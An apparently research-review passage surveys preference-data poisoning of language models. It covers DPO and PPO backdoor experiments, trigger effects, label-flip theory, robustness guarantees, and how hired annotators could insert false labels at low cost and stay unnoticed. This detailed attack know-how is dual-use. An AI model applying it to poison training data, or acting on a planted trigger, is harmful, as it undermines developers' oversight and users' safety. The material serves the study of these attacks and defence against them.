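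The largest language model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen3, came out in 2025. No one knows whether a much larger model would be easier or harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Sanderson and colleagues found that the smallest of their four models was the safest, but four is too few to establish a trend. Modern commercial models have also had far more safety training than those in *GREAT*, and on the evidence above that should make a harmful backdoor more difficult to plant through the reward model.

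Sanderson and colleagues regard a newer training method, group relative policy optimisation, as essentially immune to preference poisoning because it uses a program instead of a reward model to check each answer against a rule. This holds for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For Nemotron 3 Nano, however, Nvidia combined the same method with a reward model trained on human preferences, so false labels can still enter the training data. Automatic checking is not complete protection either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data among the training tasks was enough to plant a jailbreak backdoor without any preference labels.

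## Experiments that poison direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs that already contain the attacker's preferred answer. With PPO, the model has to write that answer itself before training can favour it, which seems to have stopped many of the attacks. If the resistance in the earlier experiments came from reinforcement learning, DPO should be easier to poison.

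Experiments that poison direct preference optimisation (DPO) have had mixed results. One team planted a harmful backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, while another poisoned 10% and changed only a minority of the model's answers. The difference seems to come mostly from what the attackers could choose and what they were trying to plant, and rather little from DPO itself.

### What one false label does

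Swapping a label removes one pull on the scores and adds the opposite one. In the landlord example the two forces were 0.18 and 0.82, a total change of 1, and they add up to one however confident the model is. Under DPO, the swap adds the following term to the gradient of the loss, from which the training program works out how to adjust the model's weights:

τ × [∇ log π(honest choice) − ∇ log π(other answer)]

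Each ∇ term is the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of one answer fastest. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that in a simplified, "log-linear" version of DPO, where each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, the whole expression stays constant throughout training. An attacker could therefore calculate the effect of every swap in advance and look for a damaging combination. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same property to design versions of DPO that limit the damage. The paper treats label swaps as a practical threat because they don't require the attacker to add many new pairs.

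In a real language model, the directions change as the weights change, so a calculation made before training is only approximate. But even a rough way of choosing pairs can help an attacker a great deal.

### Half a percent, if the attacker picks the pairs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They used the same harmlessness data and kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computing needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

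Some runs poisoned pairs at random. In others, the team first trained a model by DPO on the clean data, measured how strongly it favoured the honest choice in each pair, and poisoned the pairs with the highest scores. The clean model had learned these preferences most firmly, so reversing them creates the largest error. Two more elaborate methods, one based on gradients and one that spread the poisoned pairs over different subjects, did no better overall.

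GPT-4 then rated the answers to 200 test prompts for harm. A rating of 1 means the model refused, 3 means it engaged with the request without giving anything glaringly inappropriate, and 5 means it fully complied. The table shows average ratings for Llama 2 after two and five passes over the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
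|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the training data, poisoning about 212 selected pairs, or 0.5% of the data, did as much damage as poisoning 1,700 random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast this with the "at least 4%" that PPO attacks need, and conclude that DPO is more vulnerable.

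The comparison is misleading because it changes more than the training method. The PPO figure comes from random pairs and a single pass of PPO. Random pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5% had no noticeable effect on the DPO model either, and even the selected pairs had little effect after only two passes.

A longer preprint of the same work, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), contains a fairer test. The team poisoned a random 10% of the pairs and compared two passes of DPO with one pass of reward-model training followed by one of PPO. The two methods were about equally poisoned. The preprint reports that DPO was no more vulnerable to random poisoning, and that poisoning around 4% to 5% of the pairs was enough to compromise either method. So nearly all of the eightfold reduction in poisoned data comes from choosing which pairs to poison.

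Removing the reward model may still matter indirectly. Choosing the pairs with the largest gap in harm didn't help Rando and Tramèr's attack, but a similar selection helped greatly under DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages weakens the effect of carefully chosen pairs. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same selected pairs with both methods.

The 0.5% figure also fits Llama 2 better than the other two models. The preprint reports harm scores from an unpoisoned reward model, and by that measure poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs did only about half as much damage to Mistral and Gemma as poisoning a random 4%. After five passes, poisoning a selected 1% did roughly as much damage as the random 4%, or more, on all three models, so 1% is probably the better figure.

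An ordinary annotator could not make this selection, because it requires everyone else's honest labels, a copy of the starting model, enough computing power to train it, and permission to change whichever pairs rank highest. The highest-ranked pairs also differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, far more than chance would produce, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who guessed the wrong model might gain little, although the team compared only the lists and did not test poison selected for one model on another.

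Attacks without a trigger were much less effective because the honest labels counteract the false ones. To make Mistral harmful in general by swapping labels alone, the attacker had to control about 25% of the pairs if they were chosen deliberately, and about 50% if they were chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues call even the lower figure impractical.

### Twenty-two models and a product placement

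In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, again using DPO with LoRA. They kept the supervised fine-tuning data clean, and Sanderson and colleagues' PPO attacks had failed under that condition.

Their benchmark has two types of attack with four targets each. The first, content injection, uses a trigger to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The team added the trigger, "What do you think?", to the end of the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini work the target into the preferred answer. They did this to about 4,800 (3%) of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset.

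The attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mention the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen 1.5 14B but by less than one point in Yi 1.5 9B. The increase was below 19 points in half of the models. The target mattered as much as the model. Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump in most triggered answers but Tesla in only about 6%. The Tesla attack added less than 5 points in 13 of the 22 models. In most models, answers without the trigger hardly changed.

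Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 at 14B, then fell to 54 at 32B. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 at 13B. The families differ in training data and methods as well as size, so extrapolating to a commercial model many times larger would be unwise.

For some models and targets, the team varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the target appeared. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the result was

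log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate, both written as fractions. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The formula implies nearly the opposite. It gives 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. The frequency doubles with every additional half a percentage point of poison, but it starts so low that the first few doublings are invisible.

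The formula also can't hold over the whole range, because the equivalent line for Trump in the same model exceeds 100% of answers at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%. The formula is best read as a rough description of how the effect begins, and it doesn't support a general claim about small amounts of poisoned data.

The choice of trigger mattered more than any of this. When the team replaced "What do you think?" with "SUDO", the success rate of the Tesla attack on Llama 3 8B rose from 6% to 97%. With "please" it was 7%, probably because honest prompts contain that word often enough for their labels to cancel the false ones. The triggers that work best are therefore rare in honest prompts, which also makes them the easiest to find.

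The second type of attack, alignment deterioration, lowers one quality of the answers when the trigger appears. The team poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They swapped the labels on pairs whose answers had nearly equal overall ratings but differed sharply on the target quality, so a checker who judged overall quality would have little reason to object.

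Helpfulness was easy to damage. It fell by 21 to 58 points on a scale where clean models mostly score between 40 and 65. Honesty fell by at most 12 points. The attacker here again picks from the whole dataset, and needs the detailed ratings to do so.

### Learning to rank an answer without writing it

Some of the weak results in the benchmark make more sense given a DPO test reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). The researchers wanted a model to speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up, so the topic was the trigger. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer was hostile to AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility. They poisoned 10% of the pairs and trained two models, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with LoRA for one pass through the data.

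| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the hostile answer is more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hostile answers to new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The attack almost completely succeeded in teaching the models the ranking, but it mostly failed to produce the behaviour in what they wrote. Qwen learned the ranking slightly better than Pythia but showed much less of the behaviour.

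This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other. Suppose a model asked about AI in hospitals would write one particular hostile answer once in a million tries and one particular neutral answer 100 times in a million. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller.) Training can lower the loss by cutting the neutral answer to once in ten million tries without changing how often the model writes the hostile one. The hostile answer is now ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model still writes it only once in a million tries. The neutral answer's lost probability goes to other answers, most of which are also neutral.

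The researchers suggest DPO's relative objective as a possible explanation. Another possible explanation is that they checked the ranking on the training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts. A model could memorise which of two familiar texts to prefer without learning a general dislike of AI, and nobody tested the ranking on unfamiliar pairs. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

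Supervised fine-tuning has no such gap, because it raises the probability of the planted text itself. The main experiments in the same paper used it with poisoning rates of 2% to 10% and reached attack success rates of 82% to 100% across tasks. When Fu and colleagues moved their poison from the DPO data to the fine-tuning data, its average effect rose from 4 to 86 points in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 43 to 95 in Llama 3 8B. So reusing the chosen answers for fine-tuning helps an attacker under DPO too.

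The gap between ranking and behaviour should be narrower when the model has few alternatives. If training makes refusals less likely on prompts that contain a trigger, much of what the model could say instead is some form of compliance, whereas if it makes one neutral paragraph about AI less likely, thousands of other neutral paragraphs remain. This would help to explain why poisoning produced harmful backdoors in Pathmanathan and colleagues' models more readily than it produced hostility here, although no experiment has isolated the effect.

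### Correct labels and altered pictures

Every attack described so far leaves something false or strange in the text. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, and left the text and labels correct. One poisoned pair might show a photograph of Joe Biden, with "Joe Biden" chosen over "Donald Trump". The poison is a set of tiny changes to the photograph's pixels, calculated so that training on this pair pushes the model towards calling Trump "Biden".

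A 2% poisoning rate made Qwen3-VL 2B identify Trump as Biden in 80% of new, unaltered photographs and call red traffic lights green in 98%. At 5%, it called red cars blue in 67%. Swapping labels on ordinary pictures worked about as well (84%, 98.5% and 64%), so the main advantage of altering the images is that a reviewer who checked every label would find nothing to correct.

These attacks used no trigger, yet they succeeded with about 250 pairs, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison a quarter of their data. The most likely reason is that the target was narrow. The clean data consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, and probably included few comparisons that would correct a mistake about traffic lights. A question about the colour of a light also has few possible answers, so learning to rank one above another easily changes which one the model writes.

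Jian and Yang assume that the attacker has the exact model the victim starts from. This is reasonable when the victim fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, but much less reasonable when the victim is a company that trains its own.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in too many ways for their poisoning rates to be compared directly. The choice of pairs explains the lowest rate for text models, but it matters less elsewhere. When Jian and Yang picked their altered images at random instead of by predicted effect, success fell by only 6 or 7 points.

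The measures are not comparable either. An average harm rating of 3.4 could mean that every answer is slightly improper, or that some are refusals and others comply fully. *TPO* (2026), which tests a more robust form of DPO with 10% to 40% of labels swapped, reports how often the trained model ranks clean test pairs correctly. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but the hostility experiment shows how much a model's rankings can differ from its behaviour, so rankings alone don't show whether users would notice a difference.

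Differences between models also matter, but less than they first appear to. Both the benchmark and the hostility test included Qwen2.5 7B. In the benchmark, at a poisoning rate of 3%, its mentions of Starbucks rose by 78 points and its mentions of Trump by 2. In the hostility test, at a rate of 10%, it turned hostile to AI in 7% of answers. The two teams started from different fine-tuned versions, but the same model family can evidently look very vulnerable or nearly immune depending on what the attacker wants it to say.

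LoRA can't explain the disagreement, since all four teams whose attacks this section describes in detail used it. But its use limits how far the results apply to developers who train all of a model's weights. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test full training, and it could plausibly make poisoning either easier or harder.

The random runs by Pathmanathan and colleagues most closely match the position of a hired annotator. They suggest that an annotator who writes prompts as well as ranking answers would need to poison 4% to 5% of the data, or roughly 1,700 to 2,100 pairs in a dataset of this size, to create a general harmful backdoor. An annotator who can only choose between two answers would need to falsify about half of all the labels to cause broad harm. Annotators could improve on random choice by falsifying the most clear-cut cases they see, but a second annotator would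 disagree most obviously on those cases.

Fu and colleagues' product placement and the hostility test both require the attacker to write answers, so, like Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, they better fit a contributor to a public dataset. Such a contributor might also be able to choose pairs in the way that made 0.5% sufficient. But they would usually have to choose them before the developer's starting model was public, using some other model. Judging by the overlap between Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2, selecting with another model could preserve part of the advantage or almost none of it.

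## Theory of how many false labels an attacker needs

In the experiments on text models, attackers needed between 0.5% and about half of the preference pairs. Much of this range can be explained by the number of honest labels on the same kind of comparison, since the attacker mainly has to outweigh those. It is less clear whether an attacker needs more false labels as the dataset grows. The mathematical results mostly suggest that the number rises, but the largest experiment on the question, which did not use preference data, suggests that it doesn't.

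### Random errors and coordinated errors

Suppose honest annotators who compare a safe answer with an unsafe one prefer the safe answer 75% of the time. If a fraction e of the labels then flips at random, the share that favours the safe answer becomes

0.75(1 − e) + 0.25e = 0.75 − 0.5e

This stays above one half until e reaches 50%. Random errors flip labels in both directions between "safe" and "unsafe", so they partly cancel out.

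If an attacker supplies a fraction f of all the labels and always picks the unsafe answer, the safe answer's share falls to 0.75(1 − f), which is below one half once f exceeds one third. An attacker who can rewrite other people's labels needs fewer, just over 25 in every 100, because they can choose to change only labels that favour the safe answer.

If honest annotators prefer the safe answer with probability p, an attacker has to supply more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the labels to make the unsafe answer the majority choice. That threshold is 44% when p is 0.9, but only 9% when p is 0.55. Close comparisons therefore take fewer false labels to reverse, although an attacker gains little by reversing a choice on which people were almost evenly split.

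With a secret trigger, f is close to 100% on the prompts that contain it, even if the attacker's pairs make up 0.1% of the dataset. The attacker still needs enough pairs for the model to learn that the trigger changes which answer is better, and a majority calculation doesn't give that number.

Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rate. If a fraction e of labels flips at random and a share q of the resulting labels favors the safe answer, the share before the flips was (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With 20% random errors, an observed share of 65% implies an original share of 75%. Some versions of DPO build this correction into the loss. *SquareχPO* (2025) points out that an earlier guarantee for such a method covers only random flips at a known rate.

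The same correction increases the error when the false labels are coordinated. If an attacker supplies 40% of the labels, the safe answer's observed share falls to 45%. A developer who assumes 20% random errors would adjust this to 42%. A developer who knows that 40% of the labels are false, but believes they are random, would adjust it to 25%.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested a corrected version of DPO on Llama 2 7B, with 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels falsely favouring harmful answers. The corrected version's harm scores, where lower is better, were 3.38, 3.60 and 3.96. Ordinary DPO scored 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67, so the correction lowered the score slightly at the two lower rates and raised it at the highest. Some of these small differences may be due to chance. The team's own method did better, with scores from 2.54 to 2.94, but it needs a separate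 set of examples that show the bias, so a developer would have to know roughly what the attacker wanted before using it.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest number of flipped labels that would produce a given reward model. They started with a simplified design in which a frozen language model turns each answer into n numerical features. Training adjusts only a final layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

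The labels affect the trained weights only through n totals, one per feature. Each total is the sum of the first answer's value for that feature minus the second's, over the pairs where the label favours the first answer. Any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

A small example shows why this helps an attacker. Suppose a reward model has one feature and four pairs, with feature differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and honest annotators always prefer the first answer. The total is then 6. An attacker can lower it to 3 by flipping the last three labels or by flipping only the first.

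The general problem starts from an attack that somebody has already designed. Let θ₀ be the list of honest labels, written as probabilities that the first answer wins, and let θ₁ be the list after the attack. Let Φ be the table of feature differences, with one column per pair. The attacker looks for a change ζ to the honest labels that solves

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ₁ − θ₀) and 0 ≤ θ₀ + ζ ≤ 1

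where ‖ζ‖ is the total amount of label change. Standard software can solve this because it is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The attacker then rounds the resulting probabilities to actual labels.

Kusaka and colleagues also derived limits on the lowest possible cost. Let d be the part of θ₁ − θ₀ that affects the totals, which leaves out any label changes that cancel each other. Then

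(sum of squares of d) / (largest entry of d) ≤ minimum cost ≤ sum of the entries of d

where all entries count as positive. The upper limit holds if adding d to the honest labels keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, a looser limit applies, which is never higher than the cost of the original attack. In the example, d is (−0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the limits are 1 and 1.5, and the true minimum is one flip. In simulations with random features, the two limits differed by a factor of about three to four.

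An attacker can flip fewer labels when there are many more pairs than features, because many different sets of labels then give the same totals. In the simulations, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. A reward model with more features is harder to attack in this sense.

On real data, Kusaka and colleagues' method only modestly reduced the number of flipped labels. They flipped 5% of the labels using RankPoison, the attack that makes models write longer answers, and then used their method to remove unnecessary flips. They trained three models with DPO, updating all the weights rather than just a final layer.

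| Dataset | Pairs | Reduction in flipped labels | Remaining poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | none | 5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% | 4.3% to 4.6% |
| Anthropic's dataset | 160,800 | 20% to 30% | 3.5% to 4.0% |

The largest reductions in flipped labels also weakened the attack. On Anthropic's dataset, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer on average, while the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. On the two Llama 2 models, the reduced attack kept about four fifths of the effect. An attacker may therefore be able to get part of the reduction by flipping fewer labels in the original attack and accepting a weaker effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduced attack worked about as well as the original.

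Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but the attacker needs far more than an annotator would normally have: the whole labelled dataset, the freedom to choose which labels to flip, and the features that the developer's model computes. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. If the developer trains the whole model, the features change during training, and the theory then shows only that the attacker's chosen reward model is one possible result.

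### Targeting a single answer

An attacker who wants to promote one answer may need very few false labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks that flip existing labels to make a reward model rank a chosen target above or below the alternatives. To promote an answer, one method flips the labels of pairs whose rejected answer resembles the target. It is simple enough that an annotator could approximate it by eye. Another method uses gradients to estimate how each flip would change the target's score, but it required too much computation to run on a language model.

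The team used about 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a reward model based on LLaMA 7B. They tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, which should be the hardest case. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for a 100% success rate.

Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset, in which a limited set of prompts and answers recurs many times. Many pairs contain an answer almost identical to the target, so flipping the label on any of them helps the attack. The 0.3% figure also reflects an extremely narrow target, since few honest labels concern one particular answer. It is weak evidence of how many labels an attacker would need to make a model generally harmful.

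The effect also persisted after reinforcement learning. With 1% of the labels flipped, the trained language model chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. With 5% flipped, it did so 99% of the time. The team ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost.

Results in other settings varied a lot. When the same methods promoted a movement sequence for a simulated robot, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time for one type of robot and just over half the time for two others. For product recommendations, flipping 1% of the labels succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, and flipping 5% succeeded 100% of the time. Against a simpler, linear reward model for the same recommendations, the attack needed twice as many false labels to reach 100%.

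In most of these tests, the attacker saw the entire dataset. Wu and colleagues also limited the attacker to part of the data in the robot and video-game tests, and the success rate fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less. So incomplete access doesn't necessarily defeat the attack, but nobody repeated this test on the language model.

### What a guarantee covers

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* studies how a developer can defend against false labels. Its basic method, Trim-K, assumes that the attacker has flipped at most K of the N labels. It gives each pair of answers a score equal to τ times the length of the difference between their feature vectors, which is the most that flipping the label could change the gradient. It then removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not the attacker flipped their labels.

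However the attacker chooses the flips, the gradient will differ from that of ordinary DPO on the clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

Here S is the sum of the K scores that Trim-K removed, and δ is the highest score that remains. The (Kδ + S)/N term accounts for the harm from discarding honest pairs, and the other term accounts for the flips that survive. If every pair had the highest possible score, the limit would be 0.06τ with 1% of labels flipped and 0.31τ with 5%, so it grows roughly in proportion to the share of false labels.

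The guarantee requires the developer to know an upper limit on the number of flips, the model to belong to the simplified log-linear class, and training to stay within a bounded region around the starting model. Overestimating K sacrifices honest data, and underestimating it invalidates the guarantee.

The limit on the change in the final model is the expression above divided by a number that measures how firmly the data determine the model's weights. That number depends on whatever the data determine least firmly. If a backdoor's trigger appears in only 0.5% of the pairs, those pairs alone determine how the model should respond to it. Halving the number of poisoned pairs halves the limit on the gradient error, but it can also halve the divisor, so the guarantee may be no stronger against a small backdoor than against a larger one.

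Guarantees for other training methods have a similar gap. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) presents methods that can find a nearly optimal policy even if an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the pairs, including the answers as well as the labels. The guarantees assume, roughly, that the honest data include enough examples of the relevant situations, but honest data hardly cover a secret trigger. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the best guarantees for related problems worsen in proportion to ε, the attacker's share of the data. A fixed number of false labels, such as 200, therefore weakens these guarantees less in a larger dataset.

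### From rates to hours of work

A poisoning rate is easier to judge when converted into labour time. The table assumes three minutes per comparison, which may be too little for long or technical answers.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | False pairs | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 pairs | 0.5% | 212 | 11 |
| 42,500 pairs | 5% | 2,130 | 106 |
| 1,000,000 pairs | 0.5% | 5,000 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 pairs | 5% | 50,000 | 2,500 |

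One person could do 106 hours of work in under three weeks, while 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work. But the attack is harder than the hours alone suggest, because a firm gives each annotator only part of the dataset. If 50 annotators share 42,500 pairs equally, each labels 850. Poisoning 5% of the set would take all the labels of two and a half annotators. If each attacker falsified only one label in ten to avoid attention, it would take 25 of the 50 annotators. A single annotator could poison 0.5% of the set by falsifying a quarter of their labels.

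Having several people judge each pair makes the attack harder still. Suppose three randomly assigned annotators vote on each pair, and attackers make up 5% of a large workforce. Only about 0.7% of pairs would be assigned to two or more attackers. To win the vote on any other pair, an attacker would need an honest annotator to agree with them.

### Share or absolute number

The table assumes that an attacker must control the same share of a dataset whatever its size. That is probably right for attacks without a trigger. If a developer doubles the honest labels on every kind of comparison, the attacker has to double the false ones to keep the same majority.

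A result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* makes this more precise for log-linear DPO. To turn the trained model into a chosen target, an attacker must flip at least

‖g‖ / (2τ)

labels, where g is the gradient of the honest loss at the target, added up over all pairs. It measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the target. Twice as many pairs of the same kind make g about twice as large, so the minimum number of flips doubles too. A developer who knew the target could use this formula to rule out any attack with fewer flips. Having enough flips doesn't guarantee success, because the available pairs may not combine to give the right change, and finding out whether they do is computationally hard in general.

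It is less clear how many new pairs an attacker would need to add. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated a number that would be enough to produce a target model, and it grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. This number is an upper limit, so attackers may need fewer pairs, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites it as the number they need. Nika and colleagues' lower limit for DPO subtracts the size of the honest dataset, so for a large dataset it is negative and rules nothing out. They also assume that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write answers with any features.

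These formulas describe a model whose training has converged. Developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, and a model may learn a rare pattern from a few dozen examples before it has been trained on the rest of the data. In that case, the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on web text, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the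 smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The fine-tuning tests are closer to preference training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When the trigger instead made the model answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. Those examples were at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

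The number of poisoned examples needed was constant only while the training settings stayed the same. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, the German attack needed 90 poisoned ones at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest. The order of the data also mattered. When a long run of clean examples followed the poisoned ones, the backdoor in Llama almost disappeared.

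The content of the clean data matters even more for preference poisoning. In the Llama tests, the number of clean refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, and the rest of the dataset consisted of harmless instructions. Adding 99,000 harmless examples therefore did nothing to contradict the backdoor. Contradictory examples had a much larger effect. After the team planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, further training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A larger preference dataset would normally contain more honest comparisons of safe and unsafe answers, which strengthen the behaviour that the attacker wants to override.

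These tests also used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. Training on preference pairs can teach a model a ranking that it doesn't act on. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies, including those of Rando and Tramèr and of Fu and colleagues, did not examine how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects an attack's success. When researchers raise the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned pairs also rises, so they can't tell whether the rate or the number made the attack work.

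To find out whether the number or the share of false pairs matters, someone would have to keep the number fixed while adding honest pairs. If the number matters, the 2,130 false pairs that planted a backdoor when they were part of a set of 42,500 would also work in a set of a million, for the same 106 hours of labour. If the share matters, the attacker would need 50,000 false pairs and 2,500 hours. The number needed for a backdoor is probably between these two, and closer to the lower one if the developer also fine-tunes on the preferred answers, because the poisoned text then enters training in the way that Souly and colleagues tested.

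## What is known about hired annotators and the firms that manage them

A hired annotator can put false labels into a commercial model's training data by doing the job dishonestly. Careless work and fraud for money are common enough that labelling firms employ people to look for them. One contractor has admitted to sabotage, but no annotator is publicly known to have tried to plant a particular behaviour in a model.

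The influence one dishonest annotator could have depends largely on their share of the labels, and the work is often divided very unequally.

### A few people can supply most of the labels

The dataset that Rando and Tramèr and several later teams poisoned came mostly from a small group of people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. The company invited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, to chat with its models and choose between two answers at each turn. When the team assessed the most active workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

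The 20 workers averaged 4% of the data each. If the harmlessness data had been divided the same way, each would have labelled about 1,700 of the 42,500 pairs. By falsifying one in eight of their labels, one worker could have poisoned 0.5% of the data, which was enough to mislead Rando and Tramèr's reward model. The language model itself changed only at 5%, which would have required all of one worker's labels and a quarter of another's. The attack on a single topic worked at 3%, which one worker could have reached alone.

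The harmlessness labels may have been less concentrated than this. Anthropic settled on about 30 "select" workers for its regular tasks, but it also gave harmlessness work to a wider pool of workers, 115 of whom answered a survey about their backgrounds. Bai and colleagues don't report how many labels each person supplied.

The workers chose their own subjects and usually made about four comparisons in a conversation. In the last phase of collection, those hired through the freelancing site Upwork could also rewrite one of the model's answers, and Anthropic recorded the new version as better than the original. Fewer than 10% of the 22,000 comparisons from that phase involved rewrites, but the option let a few annotators write the preferred answer themselves, as Baumgärtner and colleagues' brand attack requires. Anthropic also updated the models about once a week during this phase, so a dishonest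 worker could have checked whether an attack was working and adjusted it.

Bai and colleagues checked the workers' writing rather than their labels, assuming that people who wrote interesting conversations would also be good judges. Gold questions, which test annotators on tasks with known answers, were hard to use because every conversation was different. When the team later compared labels on about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A worker who falsified one label in eight would still have agreed with the researchers about 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from honest work.

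But this concentration only helps an attacker who gets into the small group. An occasional worker would have contributed very little. The regulars were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff over Slack, and 20 or 30 people are few enough to investigate one by one.

### Larger workforces and narrower jobs

The workforces have grown a great deal since 2022. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media.

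If 10,000 people shared the labelling equally, each would supply 0.01% of the labels. An attacker would need 50 accomplices who falsified every label to reach 0.5%, and 500 to reach 5%. But an equal division is unlikely. The Pulitzer Center describes workers at Mindrift, another AI training platform, who waited weeks or months for a first task in 2025, while one of them kept seeing "the same few names" get the work. If 100 of the 10,000 people split half the labelling equally, each would again supply 0.5%. Nobody outside the companies knows how the work is divided.

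Using specialists can also concentrate labels among a few people. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers and other experts for their judgements, and a project may have only a few dozen of them. A pharmacist who supplies a tiny share of all the labels might supply a large share of those about one drug.

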